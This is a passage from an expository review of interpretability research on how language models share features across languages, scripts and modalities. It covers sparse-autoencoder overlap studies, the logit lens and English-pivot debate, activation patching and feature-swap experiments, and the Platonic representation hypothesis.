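Lindsey and colleagues measured how common shared features are by recording which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard similarity between the features active in a paragraph and those active in its translation, and compared it with the similarity for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers, where a model has to deal with particular words, and more in the middle layers.

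According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. However, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and the models may differ in more than size.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that the feature overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. The model may be building up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, or a longer passage may just give features more chances to activate for irrelevant reasons. To test this, they compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then only the last. The last sentences had more features in common, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences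 had more in common. Both results favour the explanation that the model builds up a fuller representation, though Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so that they could control the mix of languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

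$$H=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l,$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the end. The pattern held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and also in a model trained without English. The 4-layer models did not show it, so it may require a certain depth. Some processing remained specific to each language, including the choice of determiners, such as "the" and "a".

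### One sentence in two alphabets

Translations don't hold meaning fully constant, because words in different languages rarely match exactly. Related languages also have many similar spellings, so a feature could respond to an English word and its French translation because they contain the same letters. Serbian avoids both problems because the same word can be written in two alphabets. It is the only European language with two official alphabets that its speakers use, according to *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (2023). The word for spider is "pauk" in the Latin alphabet and "паук" in Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one into the other.

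Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared Serbian sentences written in two scripts, which changes the writing without changing the meaning. The study covered five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network). The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, the units into which the models' tokenizer splits text.

Karne wrote 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian alphabets. Karne then used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to identify which features were active at the last token of each sentence. The table gives the Jaccard similarities for three of the models and the average for all five.

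| Sentences compared | 270 million | 4 billion | 27 billion | Average, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other alphabet | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Serbian paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Serbian paraphrase, other alphabet | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentence, other alphabet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated English sentence | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

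If the sets are about equal in size, the average of 0.58 means that a sentence keeps roughly 73% of its active features when its alphabet changes. An unrelated sentence in the other alphabet shares about 44% of its features with the first. That baseline is well above zero because some features respond to things found in most Serbian sentences, such as the language itself or the end of a sentence.

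The comparison with paraphrases makes it less likely that a model has learned only that certain Latin spellings go with certain Cyrillic ones. A Latin sentence and a Cyrillic paraphrase of it scored 0.47, and Karne argues that such pairs would seldom appear together in training text. However, paraphrases share a topic and probably some words. A stricter control would use sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the spider bit the cat" and "the cat bit the spider".

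Karne also concludes that changing the alphabet affects the features less than rewording the sentence. This is true on average and in the models with more than 1 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the two changes had about the same effect, and in the smallest model, changing the alphabet had the larger effect.

The main result also depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, the same sentence in the other alphabet scored only 0.08 above an unrelated sentence. In the largest, the difference was 0.44. The smallest model therefore gives little evidence of features that don't depend on the alphabet, while the largest gives quite a lot.

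The sample of thirty triplets is also small, and Karne tested only one family of models with one type of autoencoder. Karne ran no causal tests, so we don't know whether the models use the features that the two versions share.

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make Gemma 2 start translating. They found 22 that were regularly active in all four language combinations used in the search. When they amplified and ablated each feature, only one consistently improved translations when amplified and worsened them when ablated. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 and again found 22 recurring features, of which one had the expected effect. The other features may matter for some other task, but their recurrence across languages was a poor guide to their role in translation. The same could be true of many features that Karne counted.

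### Traces of the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Karne's. They rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet and looked for neurons and features associated with each version. The two sets overlapped little, with Jaccard similarities usually below 0.3. Larger models, which could translate the rewritten text fairly well, gave similar results, so a failure to understand that text does not explain the low overlap.

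Karne counted every feature that was active for a sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that responded mainly to one language, which excludes features that respond equally to many. A model could represent the meaning of a Hindi sentence with widely shared features and still use separate ones for its language and script. The training data may also matter, because both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use, whereas Verma and colleagues converted their text to Latin script automatically.

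*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that models handle script partly separately from meaning. The researchers compared Hindi and Arabic sentences with the same sentences written in the Latin alphabet. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could barely tell the scripts apart in the early layers but was almost perfect in the later ones. Adding the average difference in activations between the two scripts could make the model answer a Hindi question in the other script, with the content largely intact. Replacing the output of just five attention heads also switched its answers from Latin to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

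The model therefore represents the script as well as the shared features, much as CLIP's embeddings contain information about whether they came from an image or a caption. As with CLIP, this information may be only a label, which the language model needs to write in the right script.

### Why languages test less than senses

All of these experiments used text, which Gemma receives as tokens, not as images of Latin or Cyrillic letters. "Pauk" and "паук" start out as different entries in the same vocabulary, so they are more like two synonyms than like a sight and a sound. CLIP had a harder task in this respect because it had to recognise written words from pixels.

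Two languages also have much more in common than a photograph and a sentence do. A French translation of a paragraph about spiders mentions nearly the same things in nearly the same order as the English original. A photograph shows the spider's exact colour and posture, which a caption usually omits, and has no words to match with the caption's. A feature that responds to the same concept in English and French may therefore not respond to it in images.

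Features shared across languages in a language model do not help decide between amodal theories of human concepts and Barsalou's perceptual theory, because both predict that a word and its translation lead to one concept. Amodalists would expect someone who speaks English and French to connect "spider" and "araignée" to one symbol. On Barsalou's theory, both words would reactivate the same traces of how spiders look and move.

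The experiments are evidence against the idea that a model's features are all tied to the words of a particular language. Claude's features for smallness and antonyms respond to French and Chinese as well as English, and they affect the answers in both French and Chinese. They could still be specific to language in general. To test that, researchers could take the smallness features that work in all three languages and replace them while a model describes a picture of a small dog. If the description changed to a large dog, the features would work across text and vision as well as across languages.

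## Whether shared language features are neutral and interchangeable

If a model's vehicle for SPIDER belongs to no particular language, it should be neutral, meaning no closer to English than to Chinese. It should also be interchangeable, meaning the value it takes when the model reads a Chinese sentence would work just as well in an English one. A feature can be active in many languages without meeting either requirement.

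### The logit lens

Most of the evidence on neutrality comes from the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer's activation vectors have the same length in every layer, so the output layer, which normally converts only the final vector into a prediction, also works on earlier ones. For a vector $h$ from a middle layer, the lens computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Uh),$$

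where the matrix $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $U$ by $h$ gives every token a score. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary contained only "flower", its Chinese equivalent "花" and the French "fleur", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the lens would give "flower" for that layer.

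In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the translation blank. In the first half of the layers, the lens produced nothing relevant. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and "花" overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. English was less prominent when the model only had to repeat a word.

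*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found something similar when models wrote freely. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water" and "lake" before the model produced "eau" and "lac". Grammatical words such as "du" had no English precursor. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the broadest language training of the four.

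### English words or concepts near English

The English-pivot reading of these results is that the model translates its input into English, computes the answer in English and translates it back. Schut and colleagues lean towards this reading, at least for words that carry most of a sentence's meaning. Wendler and colleagues prefer a shared-concept reading, in which the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English output tokens than to Chinese ones.

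The lens cannot determine whether the shared features are neutral, because it measures only how a vector lines up with the output tokens. Any part of $h$ orthogonal to every row of $U$ leaves all the scores unchanged, even if later layers rely on it. Llama-2's vectors scored about 20% for alignment with the vocabulary until layer 70, then rose to about 30%, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100%. Much of what the middle layers represent therefore has little to do with the next word in any language.

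A made-up example shows how a neutral vector could still look English. Each vector has two numbers, one for how strongly it expresses FLOWER and one for language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The output vector for "flower" is (1, −0.5) and the one for "花" is (0.7, 0.5). A middle-layer vector of (4, 0) expresses the concept and is neutral between the two languages, but it gives "flower" a score of 4 and "花" a score of 2.8. If later layers add 2 to the language number, the scores become 3 and 3.8, and the model outputs "花". Wendler and colleagues suggest that English tokens line up better with concepts because the model was trained on so much more English.

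The amount of English that researchers find in the same activations depends partly on their method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods across as many as 12 models. The ordinary logit lens gave the most English. The tuned lens, which first learns a correction that makes each layer's vectors predict the model's final output, favoured the languages of the task. So did a method that doesn't use the model's vocabulary. It fits a cluster to the activations from each language, then checks which cluster a new vector resembles most. The tuned lens has its own bias, because training it to predict a Chinese answer could remove signs of English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

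Schut and colleagues also added steering vectors for topics such as animals to the models' activations while the models wrote in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. Vectors computed from English sentences generally introduced the topic more successfully than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language would work equally well. But these models were trained on far more English, so an English vector may be a less noisy estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

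Another of their experiments fits the shared-concept reading better. They blended a model's activations for "The capital of Canada is" with its activations for the same sentence in another language. Accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. We would expect this if each activation vector were the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language, although the blends tended to produce English answers.

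In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) separated language from concept by patching activations in Llama 2. One prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the end of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. When they patched layers up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon", so the patch could change the language without changing the concept. At later layers, it gave "libro", the Italian for "book".

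They then took activations for BOOK from prompts in several languages and patched in the average. If $z_C$ is the part for the concept and $z_\ell$ the part for language $\ell$, the average over $n$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}(z_C+z_\ell)=z_C+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}z_\ell.$$

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs the language-specific parts. Translations improved when models used the average, and this held across several model families. This is good evidence against separate codes, because a model could not use the average if each language had its own code for BOOK. The result does not rule out an English pivot, however, because a model that had already converted every word into English could also use the average. To distinguish shared concepts from an English pivot, researchers need models that learned little or no English.

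### Models with other dominant languages

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models represent inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, even when the inputs differ in language or data type. They also propose that this space can be partly interpreted through the model's dominant training language. They named the hypothesis after the hub-and-spoke model of the brain.

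Their results for languages suggest that English has no special role. Baichuan-2 was trained mainly on Chinese, and when it processed English text, the logit lens showed more Chinese than English in the middle layers. BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers. The tokens closest to its vectors there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But BLOOM's activations for an English sentence were still more similar to those for its Chinese translation than to those for an unrelated Chinese sentence. A model can apparently share representations across languages even when those representations don't resemble the words of any one language.

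The small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on different language mixtures support this conclusion, since even the one trained without English shared features most evenly in its middle layers. A few very active features in the last layers carried most of the information about which language to output. Switching off the features for one language and adding those for another made the translated word much more likely, though the model usually needed further adjustments before it output that word. However, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training text rose from 20% to 90%.

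Literal translation through English therefore cannot be the general explanation for shared features. The evidence better fits concepts that are shared across languages but biased towards whichever language dominated training.

The shared space may also depend on which languages are in it. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, with each bilingual model learning English and one of eight other languages. After aligning the models' English word vectors, it compared the positions of English concepts in the bilingual models with their positions in models trained only on English. In all 32 comparisons, the second language moved the concepts by more than the English-only models differed from one another. The concept of a wedding dress, for example, moved along a contrast between red and white. This may be a difference in content rather than format, since text in another language may describe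 different weddings. A shared concept can draw on what a model has learned in all its languages without being tied to the words of any of them.

### The hub with pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues found that models represent several kinds of input similarly to corresponding text. Llama's activations for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for a sum with a different answer. Representations of images were more similar to those of their own captions than to those of unrelated captions, and the same was true of recordings and their labels.

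They also ran a stricter control than the one in Karne's Serbian study. They compared the activations for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with those for two versions of a logical notation that records who sold what to whom, one correct and one with the names swapped. Both versions contain the same words, but the sentence's activations were closer to those for the correct one. BLOOM, however, did little better than chance on this test.

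Their interventions tested whether models use these similarities. Adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" made Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text more positive, about as effectively as using the equivalent words in those languages. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, found that English vectors worked best. The arithmetic interventions added the difference between two number words, such as "three" and "two", while a model was completing a sum. This could change "4=1+3" to "4=1+2+1", which is still correct. At the best strength, these interventions succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the model was evidently adjusting the rest of the sum and not just substituting one digit for another.

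Wu and colleagues tested pictures with Chameleon, a model trained on both images and text. They showed it an image of two colours, such as red and green, and overwrote the activations for the red part with the output vector for "blue" minus the one for "red". They then asked which colours the image contained. An answer counted as correct only if it named both blue and green, which ruled out a general bias towards the new word. At the best layer, more than 80% of answers were correct. They also played an animal's call to SALMONN, a model that processes sound, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the difference between the vectors for two animals' names shifted the answer in the expected direction.

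These are some of the most direct results on a code shared by text and other modalities. They contrast with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that directions from category names had no special effect on pictures in LLaVA-NeXT. The colour test was a more forceful intervention, since it replaced the visual activations in every layer from the chosen one onwards. Those positions then held little except a vector for a word, so the model could have answered by reading out the word. The sound test is harder to explain this way, because the answer was "yes" or "no". But every intervention used words to change how a model processed other kinds of input. If pictures, sounds and words share a code, activations from a picture of something blue should also work when inserted into a sentence.

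### When a model settles on a language

Even if concepts are shared, a model has to choose a language at some point. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, mapped the layers at which information about language and content begins to affect what a model writes. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one.

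To separate language from content, they repeated the test with an activation from an unrelated sentence. If this activation works equally well, the patch is passing on something general, such as an instruction to write English, but if only the matching sentence's activation works, the patch is passing on content.

In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, patches at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. They raised similarity to a reference translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not the donor sentence matched. At layer 17, the matching donor began to do better. The researchers also ran a reading test with questions that the model answered correctly in one language but not another. Patching from the successful language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 but 71% at layer 17. Patching from unrelated questions never gave much more than the 25% expected from guessing.

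Choices between closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, took effect much later. Two other models showed the same order.

| Model | Number of layers | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Choice between related languages takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

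Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start from an English default, add the content and then settle on the final language, which would fit the English-pivot reading. But the patches that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. They show that a request for English can take effect early, not that a translation from Hindi to Chinese passes through English. Dumas and colleagues also switched Llama 2's output from Chinese to Italian at layer 12, before the concept changed, so an early effect is not unique to English.

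The map also shows that a study counting shared sparse autoencoder features could miss a strong signal for English. Patching whole activation vectors put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but changing only the sparse features most closely associated with the languages put just 0–5% into English.

### Swapping feature values between languages

Two languages can activate the same feature at different strengths, and the model may treat the two values differently. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, synonym features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese, but only at several times their normal strength. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether feature values from different languages were interchangeable at their natural strength.

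They gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved in all six languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from each selected layer. The autoencoder keeps the 128 largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty on activity.

To swap values from a French solution into a German solution to the same problem, they followed these steps:

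1. Take an activation from each solution, the same number of tokens before the end of the reasoning, and encode both as features.
2. Find the set $S$ of features that are active in both.
3. Give the German solution the French values for the features in $S$, and leave its other features alone.
4. Decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct of the German activation.
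5. Run the remaining layers and see how the prediction at the end of the reasoning has changed.

If features A, B and C have values of 4, 2 and 1 in German, and A, B and D have values of 3, 5 and 2 in French, then $S$ contains A and B. After the swap, the German values are 3, 5 and 1. In symbols, if $f$ is the original list of German features and $f'$ the edited list, the activation $x$ becomes

$$x'=\mathrm{decode}(f')+\bigl(x-\mathrm{decode}(f)\bigr).$$

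The term in brackets ensures that the autoencoder's own errors do not count as an effect of the swap.

Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the swap. It is zero if nothing changes. If there were only two possible tokens and the swap moved their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, it would be about 0.09. Dividing the average divergence by the average number of features swapped gives the disruption per feature. The researchers also recorded how often the most likely next token changed.

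| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

The ranges cover the layers tested in each model. In both Qwen models, deeper layers shared more features across languages. Gemma had by far the most shared features, but swapping them often changed its prediction, partly because a swap alters well over 100 features in Gemma and about seven in Llama. Averaged over the layers, the disruption per feature was only slightly higher in Gemma (0.014) than in Llama (0.012). A feature that is active in two languages can evidently still have a value that suits one of them better.

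Control swaps tested whether the shared features carried information about the particular problem. One control took values from a different problem, and another shuffled the values among the shared features. If the features did carry this information, both controls should cause more disruption than values from the same problem in another language, and they did in 25 of 28 comparisons. One exception was Gemma at layer 21, where values from a different problem caused slightly less disruption than values from the same problem (0.0081 per feature, compared with 0.0088), while shuffled values caused far more (0.0645). Gemma's shared features at that layer seem to depend on having roughly the right strengths but to carry little information about which problem the model is solving.

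Among the researchers' examples of widely shared features, several responded to the full stop or colon at the end of the reasoning, and one responded to the verb that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish. These features work across languages, but they track the layout of a solution more than the quantities in it.

### More similar but no more interchangeable

Bogdanov and Huang also tried to increase sharing by training a second set of autoencoders with a contrastive loss, similar in principle to CLIP's, that rewarded similar features for activations from the same problem. At nearly every layer, the features of different languages became more similar in their overall geometry. But the disruption per feature fell at only 39 of 78 layers: all 25 in Qwen, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma, where it more than doubled on average.

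The contrastive loss changes how the autoencoder encodes activations but does not change the language model. If later layers process German and French activations differently, encoding them more similarly won't make their values interchangeable. The extra training helped most reliably where the ordinary autoencoder already found moderate sharing across languages.

All five models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the problems were school mathematics. Each model solved each problem separately in each language, so activations the same distance from the end could belong to different steps of the solution. Some of the disruption may come from this mismatch rather than from differences between languages.

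The figures also depend on how the researchers extracted features. Gemma's 87–96% is hard to compare with Karne's results for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets shared only about 40% of their active features in Karne's study, but Gemma shared about 90% in Bogdanov and Huang's even when the problems were different. Bogdanov and Huang trained their autoencoders on rescaled activations but used the original scale for the swaps. When they repeated a few tests on the rescaled activations, the Qwen results held, but the comparison between the two kinds of autoencoder reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers. They got no valid swaps at the Gemma layer they tried, so the study's highest sharing figure remains unchecked.

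## The Platonic representation hypothesis

The shared features described so far come from single models, or from models that researchers trained together or joined with an adapter. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare models that were trained separately and never joined, such as an image model trained without text and a language model trained without images. They argue that such models are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

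The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that as models get larger and learn from more data and more tasks, they represent the same items in increasingly similar ways. The second is that they are converging on a representation of the world behind the data, in particular of how likely different events are to happen together. The first part could be true without the second, for example if models all picked up the same quirks from the internet. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. Pictures and text correspond to those shadows in the hypothesis.

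### Kernels and neighbours

Researchers can't compare two models number by number. Their vectors may have different lengths, and the twelfth neuron in one has no special connection to the twelfth in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare kernels. A kernel is a table of how similar a model makes every pair of items. If a model $f$ turns item $x_i$ into the vector $f(x_i)$, the entry for items $i$ and $j$ is the dot product

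$$K_{ij}=f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j).$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares an image model with a language model using captioned pictures. The image model produces a table with a row for each picture, and the language model produces a table with a row for each caption, in the same order. Representational alignment is the degree to which the two tables agree.

The made-up table below covers five picture-caption pairs. In each cell, the first number is the similarity between the two pictures and the second is the similarity between their captions.

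| | Spider | Crab | Web | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | – | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| Crab | 0.60 / 0.30 | – | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Web | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.10 | – | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.35 | – | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| Dog | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.70 | – |

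The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score asks how often the two models agree on an item's closest neighbours. If $N_{\text{img}}(i)$ and $N_{\text{txt}}(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in each model, the score for $n$ items is

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=2$, we take the two highest numbers in each row, first for pictures and then for captions.

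| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Crab, web | Web, cat | 0.5 |
| Crab | Spider, dog | Spider, dog | 1 |
| Web | Spider, crab | Spider, cat | 0.5 |
| Cat | Dog, spider | Dog, spider | 1 |
| Dog | Cat, crab | Cat, spider | 0.5 |

The average is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7. This is only 0.2 above chance, because two random lists of two neighbours, each drawn from four candidates, would share half their entries on average. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the chance level in a large collection is roughly $k/n$.

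The score ignores everything outside the two lists. Huh and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since they doubt that the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates matters. But they also report that centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole tables, had shown only a very weak trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) criticises the hypothesis because the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the neighbour score.

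### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set $k$ to 10. They compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision transformers of various sizes. Some of the vision transformers were trained to classify photographs, some to fill in hidden parts of images, and some, called DINOv2, to represent images without any labels. Others were CLIP's image encoders, which were trained using captions. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

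The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image models, in a roughly linear relationship. CLIP's encoders aligned best with the language models, but less well after further training to classify photographs. The highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. Later work by Koepke and colleagues, and by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), tests how much of the result holds with larger samples and corrections for chance.

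A second experiment compared how 78 image models represented 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations, whereas weak models differed both from one another and from the strong ones. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. These are correlations, and larger size and more training data could make models both more capable and more aligned without capability causing alignment or the reverse.

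### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is the number of tasks a model has to perform. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer also work for judging distance, reading signs and predicting what happens next. Each added task rules some out, so models that can do many things have fewer ways to differ. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a very large set of tasks.

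Capacity could have a similar effect. If there is a best representation for a task, two small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger models are more likely to be able to express it. But a large model can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, so the argument depends on simplicity as well. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions even when training doesn't explicitly reward them, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency gets stronger with size.

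All of this assumes that the models have a common target. That is plausible for two image models, but an image model and a language model have different data and usually different objectives, so the best representation for one need not resemble the best for the other. Huh and colleagues try to address this problem by describing an idealised world in which the two representations do resemble each other.

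### Learning what occurs together

Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events. Each modality turns an event into an observation, such as a picture or a word. What matters is how often two events happen close together in time, relative to chance. The measure for this is pointwise mutual information (PMI),

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby events consists of $a$ and $b$. Suppose spiders make up 10% of events and webs 5%, so that chance would make 0.5% of nearby pairs a spider followed by a web. If the true figure is 2%, the PMI is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. It is zero for events that coincide only by chance and negative for events that tend to avoid each other.

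The learner in the derivation is contrastive, as CLIP is, but it works within a single modality. It receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred near each other or came from unrelated moments. If a proportion $p$ of its training pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is real as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The logarithm of these odds is the PMI plus a constant. If the learner scores each pair by the dot product of its two vectors, then with perfect training

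$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c.$$

Its kernel is therefore a table of how often things occur together, relative to chance.

The next step brings in the crucial assumption that each modality observes the world one-to-one. Every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one word, and no two events produce the same picture or the same word. Counting pictures is then the same as counting events, and so is counting words. For events $z_a$ and $z_b$, with pictures $x_a$ and $x_b$ and words $y_a$ and $y_b$,

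$$f_{\text{img}}(x_a)\cdot f_{\text{img}}(x_b)-c_{\text{img}}=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=f_{\text{txt}}(y_a)\cdot f_{\text{txt}}(y_b)-c_{\text{txt}}.$$

The two learners end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant, although neither has received any data from the other's modality.

Real pictures and captions often violate the assumption. Suppose black spiders are usually found in woodpiles and brown ones in houses, but people caption both "a spider". An image model can learn the difference, but a model that has only the captions cannot, so the two tables will differ. The result also requires the world to be smooth in a technical sense, because not every table of numbers can be a table of dot products. Huh and colleagues call this condition somewhat strict but expect that it can be relaxed. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, not by judging pairs, so the derivation applies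 to them only by analogy.

Huh and colleagues present the PMI table as only one candidate for what models converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this leaves the general claim unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that models could converge on.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea in a small study of colour. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in photographs, and used the counts to arrange the colours in a three-dimensional space. They also made such arrangements from two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. These arrangements all roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. The language models' vectors for similar colours are similar, even though the models learned them from text. Amodal symbols, as Barsalou describes them, need not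 have this property.

### Conceded limits

Many of the limits that Huh and colleagues concede follow from the one-to-one assumption. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions aligned better with the pictures, as the weaker version predicts.

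"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also acknowledges that convergence may not extend to every field. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, and a system built for one narrow job, such as predicting protein structure, may do best with shortcuts that are useless for anything else. Researchers may also cause some of the convergence, because they tend to want systems that think like people and to favour designs that run well on existing hardware. This preference for certain designs is a real alternative to the three proposed causes, because nearly all the models in the picture-caption experiment were transformers.

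A later result depends less on one-to-one observation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) is about joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. One part of the loss trains these networks to give similar vectors to two inputs that belong together, and another stops them from giving every input the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world and the best solution is unique apart from rotations.

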